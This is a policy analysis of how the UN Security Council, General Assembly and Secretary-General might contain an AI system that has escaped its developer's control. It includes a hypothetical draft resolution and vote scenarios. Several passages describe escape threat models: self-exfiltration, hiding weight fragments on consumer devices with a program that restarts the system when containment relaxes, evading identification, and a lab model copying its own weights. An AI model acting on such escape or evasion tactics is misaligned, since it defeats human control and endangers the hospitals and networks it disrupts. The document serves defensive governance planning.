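Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* calls the United States and China the two dominant countries in AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese. France has one well-known developer, Mistral. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. No Russian company is generally considered near the frontier.

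Most of the largest data centres for AI are also in the United States, and China has the next largest share. Training a frontier model requires one of these large sites, but running a copy takes far less hardware, so an escaped system could run in many countries that could not have built it. Some of the hardware in those countries belongs to American cloud companies, which Washington could press directly without going to the Council. It would have much less influence over a Chinese, Russian or small local provider.

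The developer's home government would have several reasons to protect its company. A determination would invite claims for compensation and might frighten customers away from the company's other products. The government might also rely on the same model for its own military or intelligence work. The United States would also have its race with China to consider. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading "by a lot" and would stay ahead, so he would be reluctant to ask China to vote on how to contain an American model.

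The home government might be even less willing to disclose the facts than to accept a resolution. To find the copies, other countries would need technical details of the model, and perhaps the agents' traces that Delangue wants companies to share. Those traces would show foreign governments what the model can do and which security flaws it had used. Some of this reluctance would be legitimate, because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. But outsiders could not easily tell this caution from a cover-up. Without access to the evidence, the other four permanent members would have to decide how much of the home government's account to believe.

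The same government might still come to want help. Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat that "none can contain alone". That would be true for a government if a system built by one of its companies were running on machines the government could not reach. If copies of the system were attacking computers in another nuclear-armed state, the home government would also want to show quickly and publicly that it had not ordered the attack. Sponsoring a resolution against the system would be a convincing way to do that. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, which suggests that both see some value in being able to explain themselves.

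In the first days, the developer would probably tell its government that it could handle the problem, and keeping quiet would seem to have few downsides. The case for asking the Council to act would get stronger as copies of the system turned up in more countries, but by then shutting them all down would be much harder. The home government would also have less bargaining power. Russia or China could offer its vote in return for access to the company's records or an admission of fault, and the system would have more time to spread while they negotiated.

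## A Chapter VII resolution on an uncontrolled AI system, worked through

No government seems to have published a draft resolution on an uncontrolled AI system, so the one below is hypothetical. In this scenario, copies of an AI system have disrupted hospitals and payment networks in three countries, and the developer has told its government that it cannot shut them down. A real draft would be longer, with more preamble.

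*The Security Council,*

*Noting* that the System acts against the will of its developer and operator, that neither can reliably stop it, and that it has disrupted hospitals and payment networks in three states,

*Determining* that the continued operation of the System constitutes a threat to international peace and security,

*Acting* under Chapter VII of the Charter,

1. *Calls upon* the states concerned to freeze the accounts that pay for the System's computing, and not to retaliate against any state for what the System does;
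2. *Decides* that all states shall ensure that nobody in their territory hosts the System or supplies it with computing, and that hosts keep an offline copy of its files and logs;
3. *Decides* that all states shall interrupt the network connections listed in the annex, except those that hospitals, emergency services and the response itself need;
4. *Decides* that the developer's home state shall provide, within 12 hours, the technical information needed to recognise and stop the System, and that all states shall report the copies they find;
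5. *Decides* to establish a committee of all its members, with up to twelve independent experts who may update the annex;
6. *Decides* that the orders on hosting and connections end after 30 days unless it extends them.

Each part has a basis in the Charter and a fairly close relative among earlier resolutions.

| Part of the draft | Charter article | Earlier resolution with similar wording |
|---|---|---|
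| Determination | 39 | 2177 (2014): the extent of the Ebola outbreak "constitutes a threat" |
| Provisional measures | 40 | 660 (1990): Iraq must withdraw from Kuwait |
| Order to stop hosting | 41 | 1373 (2001): nobody may supply terrorists with funds, economic resources or related services |
| Preserving evidence | 41 | 2166 (2014): armed groups must not disturb the crash site of Flight MH17 in Ukraine |
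| Order to cut connections | 41 | 277 (1970): states must interrupt transport to and from Southern Rhodesia |
| Sharing technical information | 41 and 49 | 1373 (2001): states must give each other early warning of terrorist acts |
| Committee and experts | 29 | 1874 (2009): a panel of up to seven experts on North Korea |
| End date | 41 (no separate article) | 1298 (2000): a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea |

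### Where the drafting gets difficult

The developer's own admission would be the best evidence for the determination, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure. Without an admission, the sponsors would probably need matching technical findings from governments that do not usually side with each other. The draft does not name the developer or its country, which should make the text easier for that country's government to accept.

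The resolution still has to identify the System. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), identical copies may be doing lawful work on thousands of machines. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can use and modify open-source models with little oversight. The annex would therefore have to identify the uncontrolled copies by their accounts, cryptographic keys and network behaviour. An intelligent system would change all of these, so the annex could be out of date within hours.

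That is why the draft lets the experts update the list of connections. The Council's sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so one member could delay a new list while the copies moved. The Council has departed from consensus before. Since 2011, when its ombudsperson recommends removing a name from the al-Qaida sanctions list, the name comes off unless the committee unanimously agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. A similar rule could let the experts' updates take effect at once, though the permanent members would probably want a quicker way to stop an update they disliked.

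Under Article 40 of the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, the Council calls for provisional measures before it decides on stronger ones, so they fit awkwardly in a resolution that also orders servers shut down. The Council could instead adopt two resolutions, as it did over Kuwait in 1990, when it cited Articles 39 and 40 in the first and imposed sanctions in the second. The request not to retaliate may be the most valuable line in the first resolution on the System, because a government under attack could easily mistake the System for a hostile state.

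The end date makes the draft easier to vote for, because without one the orders would continue until the Council voted to lift them, and any permanent member could veto that. But it also allows any permanent member to end the orders, possibly too soon, by vetoing an extension. Gruetzemacher warns that if governments relax containment before they have eliminated the system, they will have to start over. In his example, a system hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that governments are relaxing their measures, the program restarts the system. If the end date were published, the program would not have to infer the timing. The Council could reduce this risk by keeping the duties to monitor and report in force for a year, since those cost much less than a shutdown.

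### From the Council to a company's servers

The order to stop hosting is addressed to states, but companies own most of the servers. The United States has had a law for carrying out Council measures since 1945, the United Nations Participation Act. Section 5 lets the President act through any agency he chooses, "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law", when the Council calls on the United States to apply measures it has decided on under Article 41 (reproduced in *United Nations Participation Act* by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office). He may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and means of communication between foreign countries or people and the United States (Counsel Stack, *22 U.S.C. § 287c*). Wilful violation of his orders is a crime.

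This clearly covers a link between a data centre in Virginia and one in Brazil. It less clearly covers a server in Virginia that a company in Texas rents, because section 5 is mainly about dealings with foreigners. But the section also mentions dealings "involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which government lawyers could read more broadly. For a system confined to American machines, the President would probably need other powers as well.

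Where section 5 does apply, it has an advantage over the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law that Presidents normally use for sanctions. That law exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge blocked President Trump's ban on downloads of TikTok partly because of those exemptions. The Participation Act has no such exemptions, according to a commentary in *United Nations Participation Act of 1945* (1945), from the compliance service TURBOFAC. A cloud company arguing that model weights are informational materials would therefore have a weaker case if the Council had ordered the cut. For the same reason, the drafters should cite Article 41 by name, although American practice doesn't seem to require it.

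The President has to issue an executive order to use Section 5, and existing orders cover other subjects. One, published by GovInfo, delegates his powers to the Secretaries of State and Commerce, but only for arms embargoes, and directs agencies to suspend licences where necessary. White House lawyers could adapt that wording in a few hours if they had prepared for it.

In the European Union, member governments normally first adopt a unanimous decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, then a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The regulation binds companies in all 27 countries directly, and national authorities enforce it. The EU aims to finish within 30 days of a Security Council resolution, but it can move faster. In August 1990, its predecessor banned trade with Iraq two days after the Security Council ordered sanctions.

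An AI system fits this procedure badly. Article 215 covers relations with countries outside the EU and measures against people, groups and "non-State entities". A regulation could forbid services to the front companies or account holders that the system uses. Article 215 would be a weaker basis for ordering a server in Frankfurt to be switched off because of what runs on it, and Germany might have to rely on its own emergency powers.

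Britain might gain the most from a resolution. A 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. But under the United Nations Act 1946, ministers can make an order to carry out measures the Council calls for under Article 41. A binding resolution would give them a legal basis within a day. Ministers could not go beyond what the Council required, and they lost an asset-freezing case in 2010 partly because they had done so. Australia, Canada and Singapore have similar laws.

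China may depend less on a special law, because its authorities already direct companies closely and have begun to plan for AI emergencies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September set four levels of severity and describe how providers should respond. The researchers add that Chinese rules still deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, so the existing plans may not help much with a system that resists shutdown.

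### States without a law, and states that refuse

A government without a law for carrying out Council orders can still ask hosting companies to suspend the system's accounts. Many would probably agree, since their terms of service usually let them suspend a customer who attacks others. But a company would worry about lawsuits if it shut down a hospital's records by mistake. The Council could add a clause barring such claims, as it did in 1991 for Iraqi claims over contracts that its sanctions had stopped. Police could also seize servers under ordinary laws against hacking, but that usually takes a warrant for each address.

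A state that refuses would breach the Charter, but the breach alone would not shut down its servers. The Council could impose sanctions, but these would need another vote and take months to have any effect. Other states could cut their own connections to the networks involved, which might contain the copies without the host's help. This is the main reason for a separate order on connections. However, ordinary users in the refusing country would lose the same connections.

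Even a permanent member can vote for sanctions and then break them. The United States supported sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, but in 1971 Congress passed a law that let companies import Rhodesian chromium. An American court agreed that this broke the country's treaty obligations but held that it could do nothing about it. Congress did not restore the ban until 1977. An American company that lost a valuable data centre to a Council order might ask Congress for a similar exception.

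### What authorising force would add

The draft does not authorise force. To authorise it, the Council could use the wording of Resolution 678, which in November 1990 let states use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. States could then lawfully bomb a data centre, or hack into it, without the host government's consent. This power would matter most if every copy of the AI system were in one or two places and the host government refused to act.

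Bombing would destroy the copies in one building, and the system could continue from any others. The attack would also destroy the logs that investigators need to find the other copies, and it would kill people if anyone was at work. Gruetzemacher notes that even ordinary shutdown orders work only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which may not be true if it has moved onto consumer devices.

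The options for a system that has spread worldwide are much worse. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent to fight the system. He chose them because governments could, in principle, carry them out alone and quickly. Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer thinks a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI designed to hunt the system would need to be about as unconstrained as its target, so by authorising one the Council might create a second problem. It is hard to imagine the Council's fifteen members agreeing to any of these options before the damage was already catastrophic.

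### How much time there would be

Published studies of loss-of-control response do not reliably estimate how many hours or days there would be to respond. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable system becomes independent but before it sets up backup copies elsewhere. He does not say how long it lasts, but he warns that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. Somani and colleagues conclude that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

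The experimental evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. This shows that a model may copy itself, but not how quickly one could spread if people tried to stop it.

The most detailed study is a set of crisis exercises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, asked current and former American officials and policy analysts to play the President's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. The researchers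 wrote the one-week delay and the speed of the spread into the scenario, so neither is evidence of how fast a real system would move. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know, starting with who was responsible for the attack.

Governments' response time is easier to estimate. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Zhang and colleagues. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's new law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. If a government heard after two days, spent a day checking the report, and got a vote two days later, and the main host countries then took two more days to issue their orders, the shutdown would begin about a week after the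 developer noticed the incident. This assumes no serious disagreement, and the OpenAI incidents suggest that the developer may take days or weeks to notice.

At the Council's September 2025 debate, Secretary-General Guterres said that AI-enabled cyberattacks can disrupt critical infrastructure within minutes, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. No Council procedure could prevent damage at that speed, so a resolution could only limit how long the damage lasted and how far it spread.

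### Four situations

The votes and dates in this table are judgements based on what the permanent members have said about AI and how fast the Council acted in past crises. The dates are in days from the first request to the Council. The "earliest useful date" is the first day the draft could plausibly pass and still make a difference.

| Situation | Likely vote (for, against, abstaining) | Result | Earliest useful date |
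|---|---|---|---|
| The system runs only in the United States, and Washington wants help | 15–0–0 | Passes | Day 1 or 2 |
| The system runs only in the United States, and Washington denies the danger | 10–1–4 | American veto | None |
| The system began in China and has spread | 13–0–2 | Passes if China accepts the text | About day 7 |
| Copies run in many states, none of them a permanent member | 15–0–0 | Passes | Day 2 or 3 |

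#### The United States asks for help

No Council member would have much reason to vote against an American request for help with an American system, and Russia and China would find it hard to justify even an abstention. The President could also move quickly at home. Under the *United Nations Participation Act of 1945*, the American ambassador to the UN serves at the President's pleasure, so the President controls both the American vote and the order to American companies.

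The resolution would add little inside the United States, where Washington can already send in police, engineers or soldiers. It would be more useful abroad. Before any copies got out, it would oblige other states to refuse to host them, including states whose hosting companies Washington cannot easily pressure. Determining that the system threatened international peace might be slightly awkward while all the damage was in one country, but the sponsors could reasonably answer that the threat was the system's spread.

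The bigger doubt is whether Washington would go to the Council before copies had spread abroad.

#### The United States denies the danger

If the United States said that the developer had the problem under control, it would veto the draft. China, Russia and most of the elected members might vote in favour. Britain, France and a couple of other American allies might well abstain. If two more members also abstained, the draft would fall short of the nine votes it needs and fail without a US veto.

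The US government might not be the only one with information, however. A developer that followed the EU code would have to report a serious incident to European officials, and a developer in California would have to tell the state government about an imminent risk to life. European or Californian officials could therefore hold a report that contradicted a White House denial. The report would have no effect on the vote itself, but it might persuade American officials to change their position beforehand.

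Other countries would lose less from the veto than they might expect. Any government can disconnect its own networks from suspicious American servers without the Council's approval. It can't switch off the servers themselves, but no realistic resolution would change that, because no country is going to use force against the United States over a data centre.

#### The system began in China

China would have good reasons to support a shutdown, because it has asked for emergency cooperation on AI and would need other countries to stop copies it could not reach. But it would resist any wording that blamed a Chinese company. The United States would want that wording, as well as the technical information. A similar dispute over COVID-19 delayed the Council for months. Hospitals failing in several countries would increase the pressure to settle, but settling within a week still seems optimistic.

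Most likely, the resolution would leave out the system's origin, and China and Russia would abstain. China did something similar in 1990, when it abstained on Resolution 678 and let other countries fight Iraq. The duty to share information within 12 hours would probably become a request, or would cover only the information China gave the experts in private. If the sponsors insisted on the original wording, China might veto the draft.

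The American vote is less certain than the table suggests. In the exercises by Smith and colleagues, players who thought China had launched the attack wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, while players who thought an AI system had escaped wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. The players believed they could not do both. An American President who suspected that the escape story was a cover for a Chinese attack would be very unlikely to support a resolution based on it.

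If the resolution passed, it would add legal duties for the third countries where most of the copies were running. It would also give China and the United States a public reason to cooperate, which might matter more than the duties.

#### No permanent member hosts a copy

The Council would find it easiest to agree if the copies were in, for example, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. No permanent member would be voting on action in its own territory, and all five would want to stop the copies before they spread there. If the developer was American or Chinese, its government would have a reason to help and could supply technical details without letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

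The resolution would add the most here. Governments with a United Nations Act could use it at once, host states could defend themselves against claims under trade and investment treaties, and a reluctant host would be legally bound to comply. The Council could also threaten force more credibly than against a permanent member. But some of these countries might have neither the legal powers nor the engineers to find the right machines, so the draft should also oblige states with that expertise to lend it.

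### The risk of a pretext

Powerful governments could abuse a resolution like this one. An order banning anyone from hosting a particular model would remove a competitor from every market in the world, and the evidence might be a few technical reports that most Council members could not check, just as they could not check the American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. ETV Bharat reported that India's ambassador raised the problem of technology denial at the Council's debate in November 2026, and a government with that concern would read the draft carefully.

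The United States and China have the most to lose commercially, and each could veto a resolution based on a false accusation against itself. France could protect Mistral in the same way. A developer in India, South Korea, Canada or the United Arab Emirates would have no such protection, so the risk falls mainly on countries outside the five permanent members, whose developers are also the ones trying to catch up.

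Some features of the draft would limit the abuse. It targets particular running copies, not everything a company sells, and its orders lapse after 30 days. It could also require the experts to publish their reasons, with details of security flaws removed, and give companies a quick way to challenge a listing. Sponsors could agree on a threshold for Council action as well. *The Loss of Control Playbook* classifies events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop, and calls those that are relatively easy to contain "deviation". The Hugging Face intrusion would probably fall into that category. A rule that the Council should not act on deviations would exclude most weak cases.

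False alarms would do damage even if nobody intended them. The *Playbook* warns that without a clear definition, people will raise alarms over minor events and come to dismiss the whole danger. If the Council once shut down a harmless system, it would be much harder to get nine votes the next time.

### The risk of waiting

The opposite danger is that the Council waits so long for proof that its orders are useless. Gruetzemacher thinks quick, high-confidence confirmation may be unlikely. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so each government would have to decide for itself when it knew enough. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria to apply in sequence and argues that escalation has to come early enough for cross-border containment to work. The Charter makes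 the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" part of the UN's first purpose (United Nations, 1945), so the Council's job includes acting before the worst harm occurs.

This objection seems stronger than the worry about a pretext, at least for measures that are easy to reverse. Some companies would lose money if the Council wrongly ordered states to preserve logs and isolate a few suspicious servers for three days, but if it wrongly waited a week, it may lose its only chance to contain the system. The balance changes for the use of force and for broad network cuts, which could kill hospital patients.

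So the evidence the Council requires should depend on the measure. The players in the exercises by Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. The Council could order such isolation for 72 hours on the basis of one credible government report, and require the experts' findings before anything broader. It should use Article 41 for this first order if any host state seems unwilling, because Article 40 might not bind that state. The home government would probably find a 72-hour order less threatening than a 30-day one, but could still veto it.

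None of this would be fast enough unless the members had settled most of the wording beforehand. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) says that an AI crisis could briefly make possible cooperation that had seemed out of reach, and recommends having "off-the-shelf" texts and procedures ready. The Council's new informal expert group on technology could prepare a template resolution. Latvia, which created the group with Greece, has said that the Council does not intend to write global AI rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. But a template with blanks for the system, the connections and the dates would not be a rule, since it would bind nobody until the Council adopted it.

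Diplomats could also rehearse negotiating the resolution. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. A similar afternoon exercise in New York, with the fifteen Security Council delegations and a draft like this one, would show which wording each government could not accept while there was still time to change it.

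## What the UN can do when the Council is blocked

A template resolution is of little use if a permanent member vetoes it. The United States might veto one if an American company had lost control of a system and the US government denied that this had happened. Other governments could then turn to the General Assembly, where all 193 members can vote and none has a veto, or to the Secretary-General. Neither can order a state to switch off a server, but both can act within days.

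### Uniting for Peace and the war in Ukraine

The General Assembly created the Uniting for Peace procedure in November 1950, after the Soviet Union had returned to the Council and begun vetoing drafts on the Korean War. Under the procedure, set out in Resolution 377, the Assembly can recommend collective measures to all UN members when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. If the Assembly isn't in session, it can meet within 24 hours at the request of nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's request is a procedural decision, so no permanent member can veto it.

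The best-known recent use followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

| Date in 2022 | Step | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Days since the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Russia invades | | 0 |
| 25 February | Russia vetoes a Council draft condemning the invasion | 11–1–3 | 1 |
| 27 February | The Council calls an emergency special session of the Assembly (Resolution 2623) | 11–1–3 | 3 |
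| 28 February | The session opens | | 4 |
| 2 March | The Assembly demands that Russia withdraw (Resolution ES-11/1) | 141–5–35 | 6 |

The two Council votes had the same tally, and Russia voted against both times. Its vote defeated the draft on 25 February but could not block the decision two days later, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

The Assembly demanded that Russia stop using force immediately and withdraw its troops, and Russia did neither. Support for Ukraine in the Assembly has since shrunk. In February 2026, a resolution for a lasting peace passed by 107 votes to 12, with 51 countries abstaining, including the United States (Massoud, 2026, *UN General Assembly backs resolution for lasting peace in Ukraine*).

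The Assembly has acted in less than six days before. Britain and France vetoed drafts on the Suez crisis on 30 October 1956, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire early on 2 November. By 5 November it had begun setting up the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. This worked because Egypt agreed to host the force and the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain to leave. The Assembly can organise help quickly if the countries concerned want it, as the Secretary-General did with the Ebola mission in 2014.

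A few members can also slow the Assembly down. During its 2025 session, procedural objections over a single amendment led it to postpone many committee drafts, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. A government trying to protect its own AI developer could use the same tactics.

### What a recommendation could do about an AI system

Suppose the United States vetoed a draft resolution on an American system on the second day of an emergency. If the General Assembly moved as fast as it did in 2022, it could recommend a shutdown about five days later. It could also publish the list of accounts and network connections that the Council would have annexed to its resolution, and governments that wanted to protect themselves would probably use it.

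A General Assembly recommendation would have much weaker legal effect than a Security Council decision. Article 25 would not require states to carry it out, and Article 103 would not protect a government that broke a trade treaty by doing so. The American and British laws on carrying out UN measures cover only those the Security Council adopts under Article 41, so an Assembly resolution would give neither government new powers.

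Force would be even harder to justify. Resolution 377 mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but an uncontrolled AI system would most naturally count as a threat to the peace. The International Court of Justice held in its 1962 *Certain Expenses* opinion that only the Council can order coercive action. A state that bombed a foreign data centre on the Assembly's recommendation would have very little legal basis for doing so.

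Governments could also dispute when the procedure applies. If abstentions left the draft short of nine votes, nobody would have cast a veto, and an opponent could argue that disagreement among the permanent members hadn't stopped the Council. This argument probably wouldn't delay the Assembly for long, since Article 11 of the Charter lets it discuss any question of peace and security that a member brings to it. But the sponsors might also fail to find nine Council members to request an emergency session, in which case they would need the support of 97 governments.

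### The two-thirds rule and the vote of November 2026

Under Article 18, the Assembly needs a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting" to make a recommendation on peace and security, and members that abstain don't count as voting. The March 2022 resolution on Ukraine therefore received 141 of 146 votes, or 97 per cent. The February 2026 one received 107 of 119, or 90 per cent, though barely more than half of the UN's members supported it.

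A recent vote on AI went very differently, with the Assembly's Second Committee approving a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57 on 24 November 2026. Every member can vote in this committee, which handles economic and development questions. The draft supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. Vzglyad lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and Brazil, China and India among those in favour.

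The sources disagree on the number of abstentions. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, put it at 42 in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. It also gives 47 for a trade vote at the same meeting, so it may have confused the two. Abstentions don't count as votes cast, so under either figure the 79 votes in favour were 58 per cent of the 136 cast, short of the 91 needed for two-thirds.

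Committees decide by simple majority, so the draft did not need two-thirds. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December 2026 and would normally apply the same rule to a text on development.

An emergency resolution on AI could get more or less support than 58 per cent, because this vote was about who should shape AI policy. Several governments that voted no gave reasons that had little to do with danger. According to EconoTimes, the United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, for the European Union, complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun.

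The Irish complaint refers to an existing plan. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to look for common understandings on priorities for AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The EU could reasonably see the Russian text as an attempt to pre-empt that process.

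The supporters had mixed motives as well. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, sees a deep split over who has the authority to make AI rules. That is probably right about rules, but the vote may not show how states would respond to an AI system that nobody could stop. Sputnik reports that the draft excludes military applications, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the committee was considering such a system.

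A text's sponsor and wording also seem to have changed how dozens of states voted. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN's voting record shows that only Argentina and the United States voted against a text on digital technology in the Second Committee's 2025 session, and that Israel abstained.

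If all 57 countries that voted against Russia's draft followed Washington in opposing an emergency resolution, its sponsors would need 114 votes in favour. But many of the 57 would probably support the resolution or abstain, because they include the EU's members, Britain, Canada and Japan, whose hospitals and banks would be among the most likely targets. It would also help if a country other than Russia sponsored the resolution and if the text left out technology transfer and monopolies.

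If the United States had just vetoed a resolution in the Council, it would campaign against the Assembly resolution too. In 2025 it voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime", though it had supported a similar resolution the year before. Russia also voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

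### A letter from the Secretary-General

Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council's attention any matter that "in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. This threshold is lower than Article 39's, since the matter only has to be capable of becoming a threat. The Council's president must then call a meeting. No permanent member can prevent the Secretary-General from invoking the article.

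Secretaries-General have rarely used the article openly. Dag Hammarskjöld did so on 13 July 1960, when the newly independent Congo was falling apart and had asked for help. The Council met that evening and approved a UN force before morning, with the United States and the Soviet Union both voting in favour. The first soldiers arrived on 15 July.

António Guterres invoked Article 99 of the UN Charter in a letter to the Council on 6 December 2023, asking for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza. Two days later, 13 Council members voted for a draft resolution demanding one, Britain abstained, and the United States vetoed it. On 12 December, six days after the letter, the General Assembly made the same demand by 153 votes to 10, meeting in an emergency special session on Palestine that had begun in 1997. The war continued for more than a year before the next ceasefire.

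A government can get a Council meeting just as easily under Article 35, so a letter from the Secretary-General is useful mainly because no government has to make the accusation. A small country might not want to tell the Council that an American or Chinese company had attacked its hospitals. The Secretary-General could describe the damage without naming anyone, and could pass on a warning from a national AI safety institute whose government preferred to stay quiet.

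It is uncertain how readily the Secretary-General would do this. The UN does not monitor for escaped AI systems itself, so he or she would depend on companies and governments for information, and a false alarm would be embarrassing. Most Secretaries-General also want a second term, which any permanent member can veto. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and if an incident occurred in the first months after that, his successor would have to decide whether to offend Washington or Beijing.

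### The Emergency Platform

In March 2023 Guterres proposed that the Assembly give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene an Emergency Platform in response to a sufficiently serious "complex global shock", such as a pandemic or large-scale disruption in cyberspace. To coordinate the response, the Secretary-General would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts for a limited period, without creating a new organisation, and ask each for specific contributions.

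The Platform would have suited an AI emergency quite well. The companies that own the servers would have taken part, which they don't do in Council negotiations, and the Secretary-General could have started work before anyone agreed on who was to blame. The Platform could not have overruled the Council or any government, but many cloud companies would probably act on a credible technical warning without an order.

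Several governments worried that the Platform would duplicate the work of other bodies or weaken their control over when the UN got involved. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, the Assembly kept the idea of a complex global shock and affirmed the Secretary-General's role in convening states during crises. It asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing powers and in consultation with member states, but did not give him the standing authority.

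The Pact also defines a complex global shock as an event with severe effects on "a significant proportion of countries and the global population". An AI system that disrupted hospitals in three countries would not qualify, at least at first. Guterres could still invite governments and companies to a meeting, as any Secretary-General could before 2024, but he would have no agreed procedure to follow and no advance commitments from them.

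### Proposals made for AI

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, commissioned a panel of experts to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Jerome Glenn, a futurist, chaired the panel, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2025 the panel called for a special session of the Assembly on AGI. It also proposed a global observatory to give early warning, a certification system for safe AI, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

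The Assembly does not appear to have called this session. An ordinary special session, unlike an emergency one, normally takes up to 15 days to open and months to prepare, so it would be of no use once a system had escaped. If held beforehand, it could settle questions that would otherwise take up the first days of a crisis, such as what counts as an incident and whom to notify. The convention the panel proposed is much more ambitious. It would set tiers of risk and limits on development, and would directly face the American objection to global governance.

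China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for countries to share information about threats and build mechanisms for emergency response. A few months later, a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference proposed a UN-centred framework for AI safety. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that national rules cannot contain a technology that crosses borders, and that no country can stay unaffected.

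Zeng and colleagues support their case with a count of AI incidents that rises from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so it partly measures how much journalists write about AI. It covers privacy and discrimination as well as safety failures. The argument about borders is stronger, and the events of summer 2026 support it better than the incident count does.

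These proposals don't settle who could give orders in the first hours. A mechanism that could only coordinate would resemble the Emergency Platform, while one that could issue orders would need either a new treaty or the Security Council, where China would keep its veto. According to Mills, China's "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 combines UN-centred rules with more open-source cooperation for developing countries. This would appeal to the 118 states that, according to a UN advisory body, took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. But open-source cooperation could make an emergency harder to manage, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

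### Who could establish the facts

The UN already has a group of AI experts approved by governments. The Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They serve as individuals until February 2029. The Republic reports that two are American and two are Chinese.

The panel's ordinary work is too slow for a crisis. It produces a yearly report that draws together existing research, and its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year. It has no investigators and no right to see a company's records. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* explains that negotiators drafting the panel's terms in June 2025 limited them to AI in the non-military domain. A government could cite that limit to object if the panel examined a system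 that might be a weapon.

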